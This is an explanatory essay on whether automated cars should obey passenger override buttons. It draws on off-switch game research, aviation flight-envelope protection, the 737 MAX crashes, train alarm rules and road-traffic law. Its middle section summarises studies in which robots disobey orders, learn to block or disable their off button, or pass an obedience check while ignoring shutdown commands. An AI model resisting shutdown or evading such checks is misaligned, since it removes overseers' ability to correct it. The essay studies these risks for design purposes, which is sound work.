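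In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact and 27 led to contact, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements during the study. Only a tiny fraction of them had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show that operators were almost always wrong to take over.

The study is good evidence that trained operators prevent some collisions, but its estimate of how many depends on Waymo's proprietary models of human behaviour. These models give a single response to each situation, while real people vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some apparently harmless cases might have become collisions if a driver had been distracted. They also did not model any collisions after the first impact.

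The simulation may be weakest when human judgement is most valuable. It relies on the car's own recordings, so if an operator brakes for a pedestrian whom the sensors missed completely, the recording may contain nobody for the simulated car to hit. The takeover would then look unnecessary even if it had saved a life.

The results also apply only to particular people and conditions. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. The cars drove on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the software dates from 2019. Schwall and colleagues warn that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often severe crashes occur, and that their operators' performance does not predict how the general population would perform.

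They do not separately report how many takeovers caused a contact that the software would have avoided. Without that number, readers cannot work out the net effect of even expert intervention. A better study would simulate every takeover, whether or not it ended in a crash, report how many crashes the takeovers prevented and how many they caused, and let independent researchers check the models.

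## When should a machine defer to a person who may be wrong?

Even a complete count of the crashes that takeovers cause and prevent would give only an average, while a car has to respond to a single press by someone who may be right or wrong. AI safety researchers have analysed a simplified version of this choice, mostly because they worry that a capable machine might stop people from switching it off. Their mathematics applies to any machine that has to choose between its own estimate and a person's command, including a car.

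### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows which, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
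- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's payoff, so staying switched on has no value in itself. Suppose the human is rational, meaning she stops every harmful action and allows every beneficial one. By waiting for her decision, the robot gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in this case, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

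They write the gain from waiting as:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do by itself. Waiting helps because her decision is evidence of whether U is above or below zero.

A robot that is certain about what the human wants has nothing to learn from her, so it gains nothing by waiting for her decision. If she might make a mistake, it does better by ignoring her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns about the human's preferences from her signals. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

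The gain from waiting shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If she presses the switch at random, she is no more informative than a bolt of lightning that happens to cut the power. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done alone. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting only if her decisions follow the action's real value. If they don't, her reversals mostly prevent actions that the robot had good reason to take.

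In this model of human error, people make mistakes often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. In one version of the formula, a person would stop an action worth +10 about 27% of the time but allow one worth −100 only once in 22,000 times. This overestimates the reliability of someone pressing a panic button, because her mistakes come from not knowing what is on the road, and she doesn't know more about it when the stakes are high.

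Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the child is unlikely to understand a driving fault or respond to it properly. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the child's difficulty is in judging the situation. A robotaxi may carry either passenger, so one fixed level of deference is unlikely to suit everyone.

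Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that such a robot has a strong incentive to wait for the human but is too inefficient to be useful to her. A car that asked for approval before every lane change would give the woman with the book no time to read.

### A car that may be faulty

Suppose that continuing a journey is worth +10 if the car's driving system is sound and −100 if it is faulty, while stopping is worth 0 either way. The passenger has a button that stops the car, and she judges correctly whether the system is faulty with probability p. She therefore presses the button with probability p if the system is faulty and 1 − p if it is sound. Unlike the robot in the game, a car in traffic can't stand still and wait for permission, so deferring here means that the car keeps driving unless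 she presses the button.

If there is a 10% chance of a fault, the two policies are worth:

continue regardless = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

defer = 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 100(1 − p) = 19p − 10

Always stopping is worth 0, so deferring is the best policy once p exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53, which means the car should obey a passenger who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. But a car this unreliable shouldn't be carrying anyone, since stopping at once is better than continuing regardless of what the passenger does.

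If the chance of a fault is 1%, continuing regardless is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 10.9p − 1, so deferring is now better only if p exceeds 0.91. This threshold rises as the car becomes more reliable, so the passenger has to be better to justify deferring. But people who rely on good automation tend to pay less attention and get less practice, as Bainbridge argued, so p probably falls as the threshold rises.

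Now suppose the button returns control to the passenger instead of stopping the car. People need time to start driving properly, and some crash, so assume a handover is worth −5 on average whether or not the system is faulty. With a 1% chance of a fault, deferring is worth 15.8p − 5.95, which beats continuing only if p exceeds 0.94, up from 0.91 when the button stops the car. This cuts the share of mistakes the passenger may make by about a third, from 9% to 6%.

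| Policy | 10% chance of a fault, press stops the car | 1% chance, press stops the car | 1% chance, press returns control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue regardless | −1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, p = 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Defer, p = 0.9 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Defer, p = 0.95 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The row for p = 0.5 describes a toddler who presses the button at random. If the car has a 1% chance of a fault, obeying the toddler halves the value of the journey.

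### How much a press should count

A press is evidence of a fault, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Take 10,000 situations in which the chance of a fault is 1% and p is 0.9. The system is faulty in 100 of them, and the passenger presses the button in 90 of those. She also presses it in 990 of the 9,900 situations in which the system is sound. Only 90 of her 1,080 presses, or about 8%, are therefore justified:

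P(fault | press) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

After the press, a fault is about eight times as likely, but the system is still probably sound. Continuing is worth 0.917 × 10 − 0.083 × 100, or about +0.8. This is slightly better than stopping, so a passenger with p = 0.9 falls just short of the threshold.

Using a single p for both kinds of mistake may make the button look worse than it is. A passenger absorbed in a book may often miss faults but hardly ever press without good reason. Let h be the share of faulty situations in which she presses, and f the share of sound ones. If the chance of a fault is 1%, obeying her is better than continuing when h is more than 9.9 times f. For a passenger who presses in only 30% of faulty situations but in just 1% of sound ones, h is 30 times f, and her press raises the chance of a fault to 23%.

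By the same inequality, the button does harm on these figures if f is above about 10%. The car should then not stop for her, even if she notices every fault. False presses could well be that common during an alarming manoeuvre, since drivers in the simulator study by Becker and colleagues often intervened while the car was already braking for a hazard. A press on a quiet road is therefore probably better evidence of a fault than a press during a swerve.

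The car could also slow down, rather than stop or ignore the person who pressed the button. Suppose slowing down is worth +9 if the system is sound and −40 if it is faulty. After a press that raises the chance of a fault to 8%, slowing down is worth about +5, well above both alternatives. The press therefore justifies taking more care, but not abandoning the journey.

### When the car misjudges its own reliability

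The main objection to letting the car make this calculation is that a faulty car may also misjudge how likely it is to be faulty. Suppose the car puts the chance at 1% when it is really 10%, and the passenger's p is 0.9. The car calculates that it should carry on after a press. But at the true rate, ignoring her is worth −1 and obeying her is worth 7.1, so ignoring her is worse by 8.1. If the 1% estimate had been right, ignoring her would have been better by only 0.09.

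The stakes are so unequal that a little doubt about the estimate is enough to change the decision. If there is more than about a 1.1% chance that the true rate is 10%, the car should obey her. That threshold assumes a fairly reliable passenger. If p is only 0.6, it rises to 58%.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) says that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who tries to take over because it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident. In the paper's model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate what she cares about. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, which may not be the one she ordered.

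If a robot's model is accurate and it makes the best use of a person's orders, it serves her at least as well on average as a robot that follows every order, and better if she sometimes makes mistakes. In the long run, it obeys her only when her order is the best one available. An engineer who requires complete obedience therefore reduces the robot's benefit to the person, and the more mistakes the person makes, the greater the loss.

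Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models of what the human wanted. When the model left out some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

Missing features matter when, for example, a car's model covers speed, comfort and collisions but not smoke in the cabin. If a passenger smells burning and orders the car to stop on an empty road, the car treats the order as a mistake because nothing in its model could justify the order.

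Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If it often would not have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A passenger may never press a panic button, so a car would have to run the check on other commands or on data from many passengers. In general, they advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

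*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers it a serious flaw, because people need an off switch most when the machine's program contains an error. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever the human orders.

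The disaster therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she does. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the engineer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

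Even a hard-coded shutdown fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Engineers could reward the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large, a robot that is working correctly will shut itself down too. If they set the reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button can still lead the robot to avoid it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a broader negative result for machines that simply maximize expected reward. The result assumes, among other conditions, that the machine gets a positive reward in some states that people consider catastrophic, much as Carey's robot does after the sign error.

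Carey also finds a flaw in the check that Milli and colleagues propose. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and records both under the same name, would appear to predict the human's orders perfectly but choose the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could pass the check and ignore every shutdown order.

Carey concludes that the shutdown command should go through a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. For a car, this supports a stop button with its own path to the brakes, which doesn't depend on the car's forecast. It gives weaker support to a button that returns control, because shutting down is worth 0 in Carey's example, whatever else has gone wrong, but a handover may be worth much less than 0 if the passenger is not ready. Stopping is not always harmless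 either, as passengers on Wuhan's elevated ring road discovered, so even a verified module can carry out a bad order.

### When each side has seen something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. The woman in the car doesn't, because the sensors may have detected a van behind her that she hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. It finds that a machine may then do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

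In one example about deleting files, a woman's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her software assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant has the information about which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
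|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she doesn't know which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The assistant does better if it runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code. If she keeps the same policy, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The assistant acts alone when a mistake would do little harm and asks when a mistake would crash her computer.

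Garber and colleagues show that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make all the decisions. Neither the woman nor the car is in that position. She may have noticed that a pedestrian is about to step out, while the car has detected the van behind. If either could tell the other everything in time, it wouldn't matter which of them decided. But with half a second to spare, she can signal only that she is alarmed, by pressing the button.

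Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a machine should defer less when the person is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the woman sees only the first digit of her version number, and the assistant does best by always asking her. If she can see the full number, it does best by asking about only one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the machine send her an extra message can also reduce deference. Deference therefore isn't a reliable measure of how well the two work together, although designers may still value it if they don't trust the payoffs.

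These results describe the best possible policies for a single decision, with a rational human and no penalty for asking her. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their stranger cases would occur in practice. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that would guarantee that a machine that learns people's goals shuts down when it should. They require that the human never ask for an unneeded shutdown and that the machine know what she has observed. A panic button in a car is likely to violate both requirements.

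### What a machine learns from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error may also learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important and never meant to discourage it.

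Orseau and Armstrong call a machine safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the machine will do the best thing next, so an operator who forces it to do something else doesn't distort the estimate. A similar method called Sarsa uses whatever the machine does next, including what the operator forces it to do, so engineers have to modify it to make it safely interruptible.

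The guarantee holds only if the machine keeps exploring, so while it is learning, it must sometimes carry on when someone presses the button, though less often over time. This is tolerable in a simulator, but not in a car with a passenger.

Designers should keep a machine from learning from an interruption only if the interruption had nothing to do with the machine's mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already given the machine the correct goal, and in their example a person interrupts a robot because of rain, which is not the robot's fault. But when a driver takes over because her car is going too fast in snow, the car should learn from it. Engineers therefore need to know why someone pressed the button before they decide what the software should learn.

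Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, consider a robot that learns to disable its button. If the robot happens to block access to the button during one trial, nobody can interrupt that trial, so it receives more reward and becomes more likely to block the button again. Hiding the button may not help, because even a robot that cannot detect it can learn that locking a door leads to longer trials. Rewarding the robot for each interruption is also difficult, because too small a reward doesn't solve the problem and too large a reward creates new incentives.

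One proposal is for the panic button to switch the robot's sensors and controls to a simulated world, where the robot goes on earning points while a person steers its real body to safety. For this to work, the robot's data must show no difference between the simulation and the real world, which would be very hard to achieve for a car in city traffic.

The timing of interruptions makes a large difference. In one test, a simulated robot moved around a grid and earned points for reaching a particular square. When interruptions began only after training had finished, the robot never disabled the button, even though its score fell from 9,967 to 5,655. Driving software that engineers train in advance and then freeze should likewise be unable to learn during a ride to avoid its button.

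The problem could return if a company retrained its software on data from the whole fleet and counted every ride a passenger stopped as a failure. The software might then use manoeuvres that don't alarm passengers, such as a smooth swerve instead of hard braking, even where braking was safer. This is speculation, but companies could guard against it by leaving button presses out of the training score.

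### Does the button come too late?

In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz object that this work on off switches deals with whether a machine will accept an interruption, when the machine may already have done harm by the time somebody notices it is going wrong. They think a button should be only one form of back-up.

One of their examples is a car that keeps learning while in use. It slows down whenever it recognizes a pedestrian waiting at a junction, and the delay lowers its score. Over time it may "unlearn" how to recognize waiting pedestrians, so that it drives through junctions faster and arrives sooner. A passenger might notice only that the journeys were getting quicker, and the car would have no reason to expect the passenger to press the button.

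Arnold and Scheutz prefer machines with explicit rules that engineers can verify in advance. For machines that engineers can't fully inspect, they propose continual testing by a separate layer of software, which they call an ethical core. At unpredictable times, the core copies the driving system and tests the copy in a simulated situation with a known right answer, while the original keeps driving. If the copy fails, a minimal shutdown system takes over the real car and brings it to an orderly stop. The driving software has no access to the tests, so it can't easily learn to pass them without behaving well on the road.

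Simulated tests could catch some faults long before a passenger would. Simulating a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk might have revealed that Uber's software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her. But the tests need realistic scenarios, and Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing them does not guarantee good behaviour. Tests of the driving software would also not cover smoke in the cabin or a person trapped under the car unless someone had thought to include them.

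The objection to a panic button is strongest when a collision is imminent. A car half a second from a crash has usually made its mistake before a passenger reading a book looks up, and earlier testing would protect her far better than a button. The objection is much weaker when the trouble develops slowly, such as when a car keeps circling a car park, because the passenger has plenty of time to press the button.

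## Who has the last word in aircraft and trains?

Aircraft and train engineers had to decide who has final authority long before designers of automated cars did. Gerdes and Thornton noted that commercial aircraft have flown with the human in charge and with the machine in charge, and the usual examples are Boeing and Airbus. Trains are more like robotaxis, because the passenger who raises the alarm can't drive.

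### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block part of the pilot's command. Airbus largely introduced digital fly-by-wire to its airliners with the A320 in 1988, and all its later aircraft programmes have had envelope protection as standard, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023).

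In normal law, the mode used when all the main systems are working, an Airbus pilot can pull the small stick beside the seat all the way back and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. They also limit how hard it can turn or pull up. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) explains that the pilot can't exceed 2.5 G (2.5 times normal gravity), although the structure has a 50% safety margin and could probably withstand about 3.8 G.

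Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots use the aircraft's full performance without overstressing it. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick back as far as it will go. Without the limits, the same pull might stall the aircraft, so he would have to judge, while frightened, how far he could pull without stalling.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the 777, have soft limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the pilot feels resistance in the controls and gets visual and audible warnings. In an emergency, the pilot can push past the resistance and exceed the aircraft's design limits, according to Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws*. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's stated philosophy that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane".

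Advocates of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006. In February 1985, this Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 ft. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 G, which bent the wings and tore pieces off the tail, but everyone survived. An aircraft that held them to 2.5 G might have hit the sea. But a computer that limited the bank angle would probably have prevented the roll.

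An Airbus and a Boeing both follow the pilot's inputs during an ordinary turn, and differ only near the limits. An Airbus loses its protections if enough of its equipment fails. In direct law, its most basic computer mode, the stick moves the control surfaces without any limits. Flight Deck Friend points out that the crew can't simply select this mode when they want to override the computers.

A hard limit is therefore a narrow version of the life rule. The pilot's command takes effect unless the computers calculate that it would endanger the aircraft, so the limit is only as reliable as the measurements those computers use.

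### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight control computers with data, including the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the aircraft stalls.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units began sending false values at 37,000 ft. Two minutes later, the computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down to prevent a stall, although it wasn't stalling. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first this seemed to have no effect.

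FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The aircraft pitched down again nearly three minutes later, less severely, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

Airbus had anticipated bad data, and the computers' filter usually worked well. But it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, according to the investigators' findings in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had pitched an A330 or A340 down. The ATSB confirmed that Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from one unit could not affect it.

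Qantas 72 is comparable to a car braking for a reflection. It shows that hard limits can injure people when the data are wrong, but one such event in 28 million hours is weak evidence that pilots would be safer without them. Pilots also make mistakes, and the stalls that limits prevent don't appear in accident reports. Altitude also helped the crew recover, and they would have had far less room if the same command had come just after take-off.

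### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override an automatic function that pushed the nose down, but on two flights they did not manage to do so in time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The 737 has older, largely mechanical controls, so these crashes were not failures of the 777's soft limits. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

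The pilots could press switches on the control wheel to move the tail back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They could stop MCAS completely by using two cut-off switches between the seats to disconnect the motor that moved the tail.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on the control wheel. He then handed the controls to his first officer, who did not counter it enough, and neither pilot used the cut-off switches. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Pulling back hard on the control column could stop unwanted tail movement on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

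Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they used the cut-off switches and landed safely. An override that works with a third pilot on board may not work for the usual crew of two.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cut-off switches, which disconnected the motor that moves the tail. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, and the force of the air at high speed made this extremely difficult. They appear to have reconnected the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

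Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had included the tail movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing therefore had not tested whether pilots could identify the problem among several alarms, as the real crews had to.

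Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX crashes all began with false angle-of-attack data, but formal authority explains little about their different outcomes. The Qantas captain could not overrule the computers at the critical moment, but their command ended within two seconds. The MAX crews could overrule MCAS, but it kept reactivating. This suggests that, in a car, limiting how hard and how long a system can act in error may matter as much as giving the driver an override.

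### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force gives a machine control in the last moments before a crash. About 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

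When the system predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot to avoid it. If he does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G and then gives control back to him, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. A conscious pilot who doesn't want the manoeuvre can cancel it with a paddle switch on the control stick.

The system can afford to wait until very late. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s (about 450 mph) with its wings level. In a 5 G pull, gravity takes away roughly one of the five, leaving an upward acceleration of about 40 m/s². The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of v²/a, or 1,000 m, and the height it loses before levelling out is:

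h = 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 m

The aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, so the pull-up has to begin about 1.3 seconds before it would hit the ground. If the aircraft first has to spend a second rolling upright, it needs another 100 m of altitude. A pilot who had seen the ground and meant to avoid it would normally have pulled up already, so a system that waits this long rarely interrupts someone who knows what he is doing.

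Air Combat Command lists three requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order separates the two duties in Asimov's First Law. The duty not to cause harm comes first, and the duty to rescue comes last, below the pilot's freedom to fly.

The order affects what the system does when it is uncertain. If it can't verify the data on the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off rather than risk steering a healthy aircraft into the ground, according to FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who keeps getting unnecessary pull-ups is likely to turn the system off and lose its protection, although this ranking would be a mistake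 if it meant missing many real emergencies.

The same paper discusses a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets the pilot start the recovery himself. A pilot who knows he is disoriented and no longer trusts his own judgement can therefore hand control to the machine.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the total may have grown since. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The individual saves are fairly convincing because the ground doesn't move, so an unconscious pilot diving towards a hillside would have hit it without the system. Waymo's simulations, by contrast, depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. But the count of saves does not include any harm from unnecessary pull-ups, and the 98% figure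 is a projection.

### A button that gives the machine control

The emergency button in Garmin's Autoland gives control to the machine, the opposite of the panic button that Gerdes and Thornton described. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger can press it, and the system chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. Autoland can also activate without anyone pressing the button, and a pilot who is able to fly can cancel it.

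The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft there without injuries.

Both pilots were conscious, although early reports left their condition unclear. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quoted the Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The pilots put on oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that they chose to monitor Autoland rather than disengage it because the flying conditions were complex.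 The day after the landing, the aircraft was flown on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 ft (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*), which is low enough to fly without cabin pressure.

The landing is good evidence that the machine can handle a real emergency. It doesn't show whether a frightened passenger would find and press the button. Two capable pilots were also there to take over if the machine made a mistake. They had final authority throughout and chose to leave the machine in control.

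Autoland avoids the worst feature of a button that returns control, because pressing it never requires an unprepared person to take over. If a passenger presses it by mistake, usually either the pilot cancels it or the aircraft makes an unnecessary landing. A similar button in an ordinary car could help if the driver passed out, provided the car could then drive itself to a safe stop.

### The alarm handle on a train

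Any train passenger can pull an alarm handle, but whether the train then stops depends on where it is. The European Union (2025) sets out the rules for passenger trains on its main rail network.

| Situation | What happens when a passenger pulls the handle | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| The train is at a platform or just leaving it | The brakes come on at once and stop the train | Cancel the braking only after the train has stopped |
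| The train is anywhere else | The driver gets an alarm, and the brakes come on after about 10 seconds if he doesn't acknowledge it | Prevent the braking by acknowledging the alarm, or override it at any time |
| The alarm's link to the driver isn't working | The brakes come on at once | Override the braking |

Near a platform, the passenger has more authority than the driver. If someone is caught in a door, a passenger standing beside it can see this better than a driver at the front. Ten seconds would be too long to wait, and a train stopped at a platform can get help easily. The European Union requires manufacturers to treat a failure of the emergency handle near a platform as one that could directly kill or severely injure someone.

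The driver has more authority once the train has left the platform. According to OTIF (2026), the intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, a train may detect this when, for example, it has travelled about 100 m or has been moving for more than 10 seconds. From then on, the passenger can report a danger but can't decide where the train stops.

Tunnels are one reason for this arrangement. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014*, a train that catches fire in a tunnel should leave the tunnel whenever possible before passengers get out. Even without a fire, a stop of more than 10 minutes can cause panic, and passengers may leave the train and walk into danger. A passenger who smells smoke and stops the train at once could therefore trap everyone in the tunnel with a fire.

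The 10-second delay also protects passengers if the driver has collapsed, because the train brakes by itself when he doesn't acknowledge the alarm. OTIF's guide says that when he does acknowledge it, passengers should be told within 10 seconds, for example by a light beside the handle. Without this signal, people might think nobody had noticed and try something more dangerous, such as forcing a door.

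Operators apply the same idea in different ways. SNCF's *Train alarm system* explains that on French TGV high-speed trains, the conductor first finds out which coach the alarm came from and why someone pulled it. The driver doesn't stop for a minor problem, and if the train needs to stop, it stops at a suitable place. On Frankfurt's underground, though not on VGF's trams, a handle pulled more than a few seconds after departure takes effect at the next station, where staff can put out a fire or evacuate passengers more quickly, according to VGF's *What to do in an emergency*.

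A driverless metro has nobody in a cab to acknowledge the alarm, so the alarm goes to a control centre. The European standard for urban trains, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, requires a microphone and loudspeaker so that passengers can talk to staff. The train may keep moving, subject to conditions, or stop at a safe location. This resembles a passenger's request for a robotaxi to pull over, except that the railway has already planned where its trains should stop.

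The standard also sets a reliability target of less than one failure to request braking in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous use. Operators may set a stricter target for driverless trains. Only a member of staff on board can switch off a passenger's alarm point. These requirements apply to the equipment, but the standard leaves the control centre to manage the alarms it receives, so a reliable alarm could still have gone unanswered during the mass stoppage in Wuhan.

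### What a car can borrow

The easiest railway practice for a robotaxi company to borrow is making an alarm's effect depend on where the vehicle is. If a robotaxi is pulling away from the kerb with a passenger's coat caught in the door, the alarm should stop it immediately, as it would stop a train at a platform. On a fast elevated road, it may be safer to continue to the next exit, but the Tesla passenger in Dallas had no button to request that.

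The 10-second rule is harder to apply to cars. A car at 20 m/s covers 200 m in that time. The delay may be acceptable if a passenger feels ill or staff need to ask what is wrong, but it is useless to the woman with the book, whose car will pass the van or hit it long before anyone answers. The delay also works on railways because a train that stops unexpectedly is unlikely to be hit from behind. The European Commission describes tracks and signals as a major reason railways can prevent accidents. A car that brakes for every unanswered alarm has to rely on the driver behind to react.

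Other traffic also makes automatic protection harder for cars. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and a map of the ground, but a car has to predict what a cyclist will do next. Its safe limits can change from one second to the next, so copying the Airbus limits isn't enough for envelope protection in cars.

Pilots also train far more than motorists. They learn to fly a particular type of aircraft and practise emergencies in simulators, yet two professional crews could not regain control of their 737 MAX aircraft. A car maker can't reasonably expect an untrained passenger to choose between several emergency controls while alarms are sounding. The override has to be obvious and work the first time she uses it.

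Auto GCAS can switch itself off when it detects that its sensor data may be unreliable, because a pilot is usually still flying the aircraft. A driverless car has nobody at the controls, so if it detects the same problem on a busy road, it still has to steer and brake with whatever information it has left until it has stopped.

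## What does the law say about overriding an automated vehicle?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty on which most European countries base their traffic laws, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. A car with nobody at the controls is hard to reconcile with the treaty's original text. The United States is not a party to the Convention.

Under an amendment that took effect in March 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle drives satisfies the Convention if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles. A system that doesn't meet them still satisfies the Convention if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that meets the regulations therefore needs an override only if they require one.

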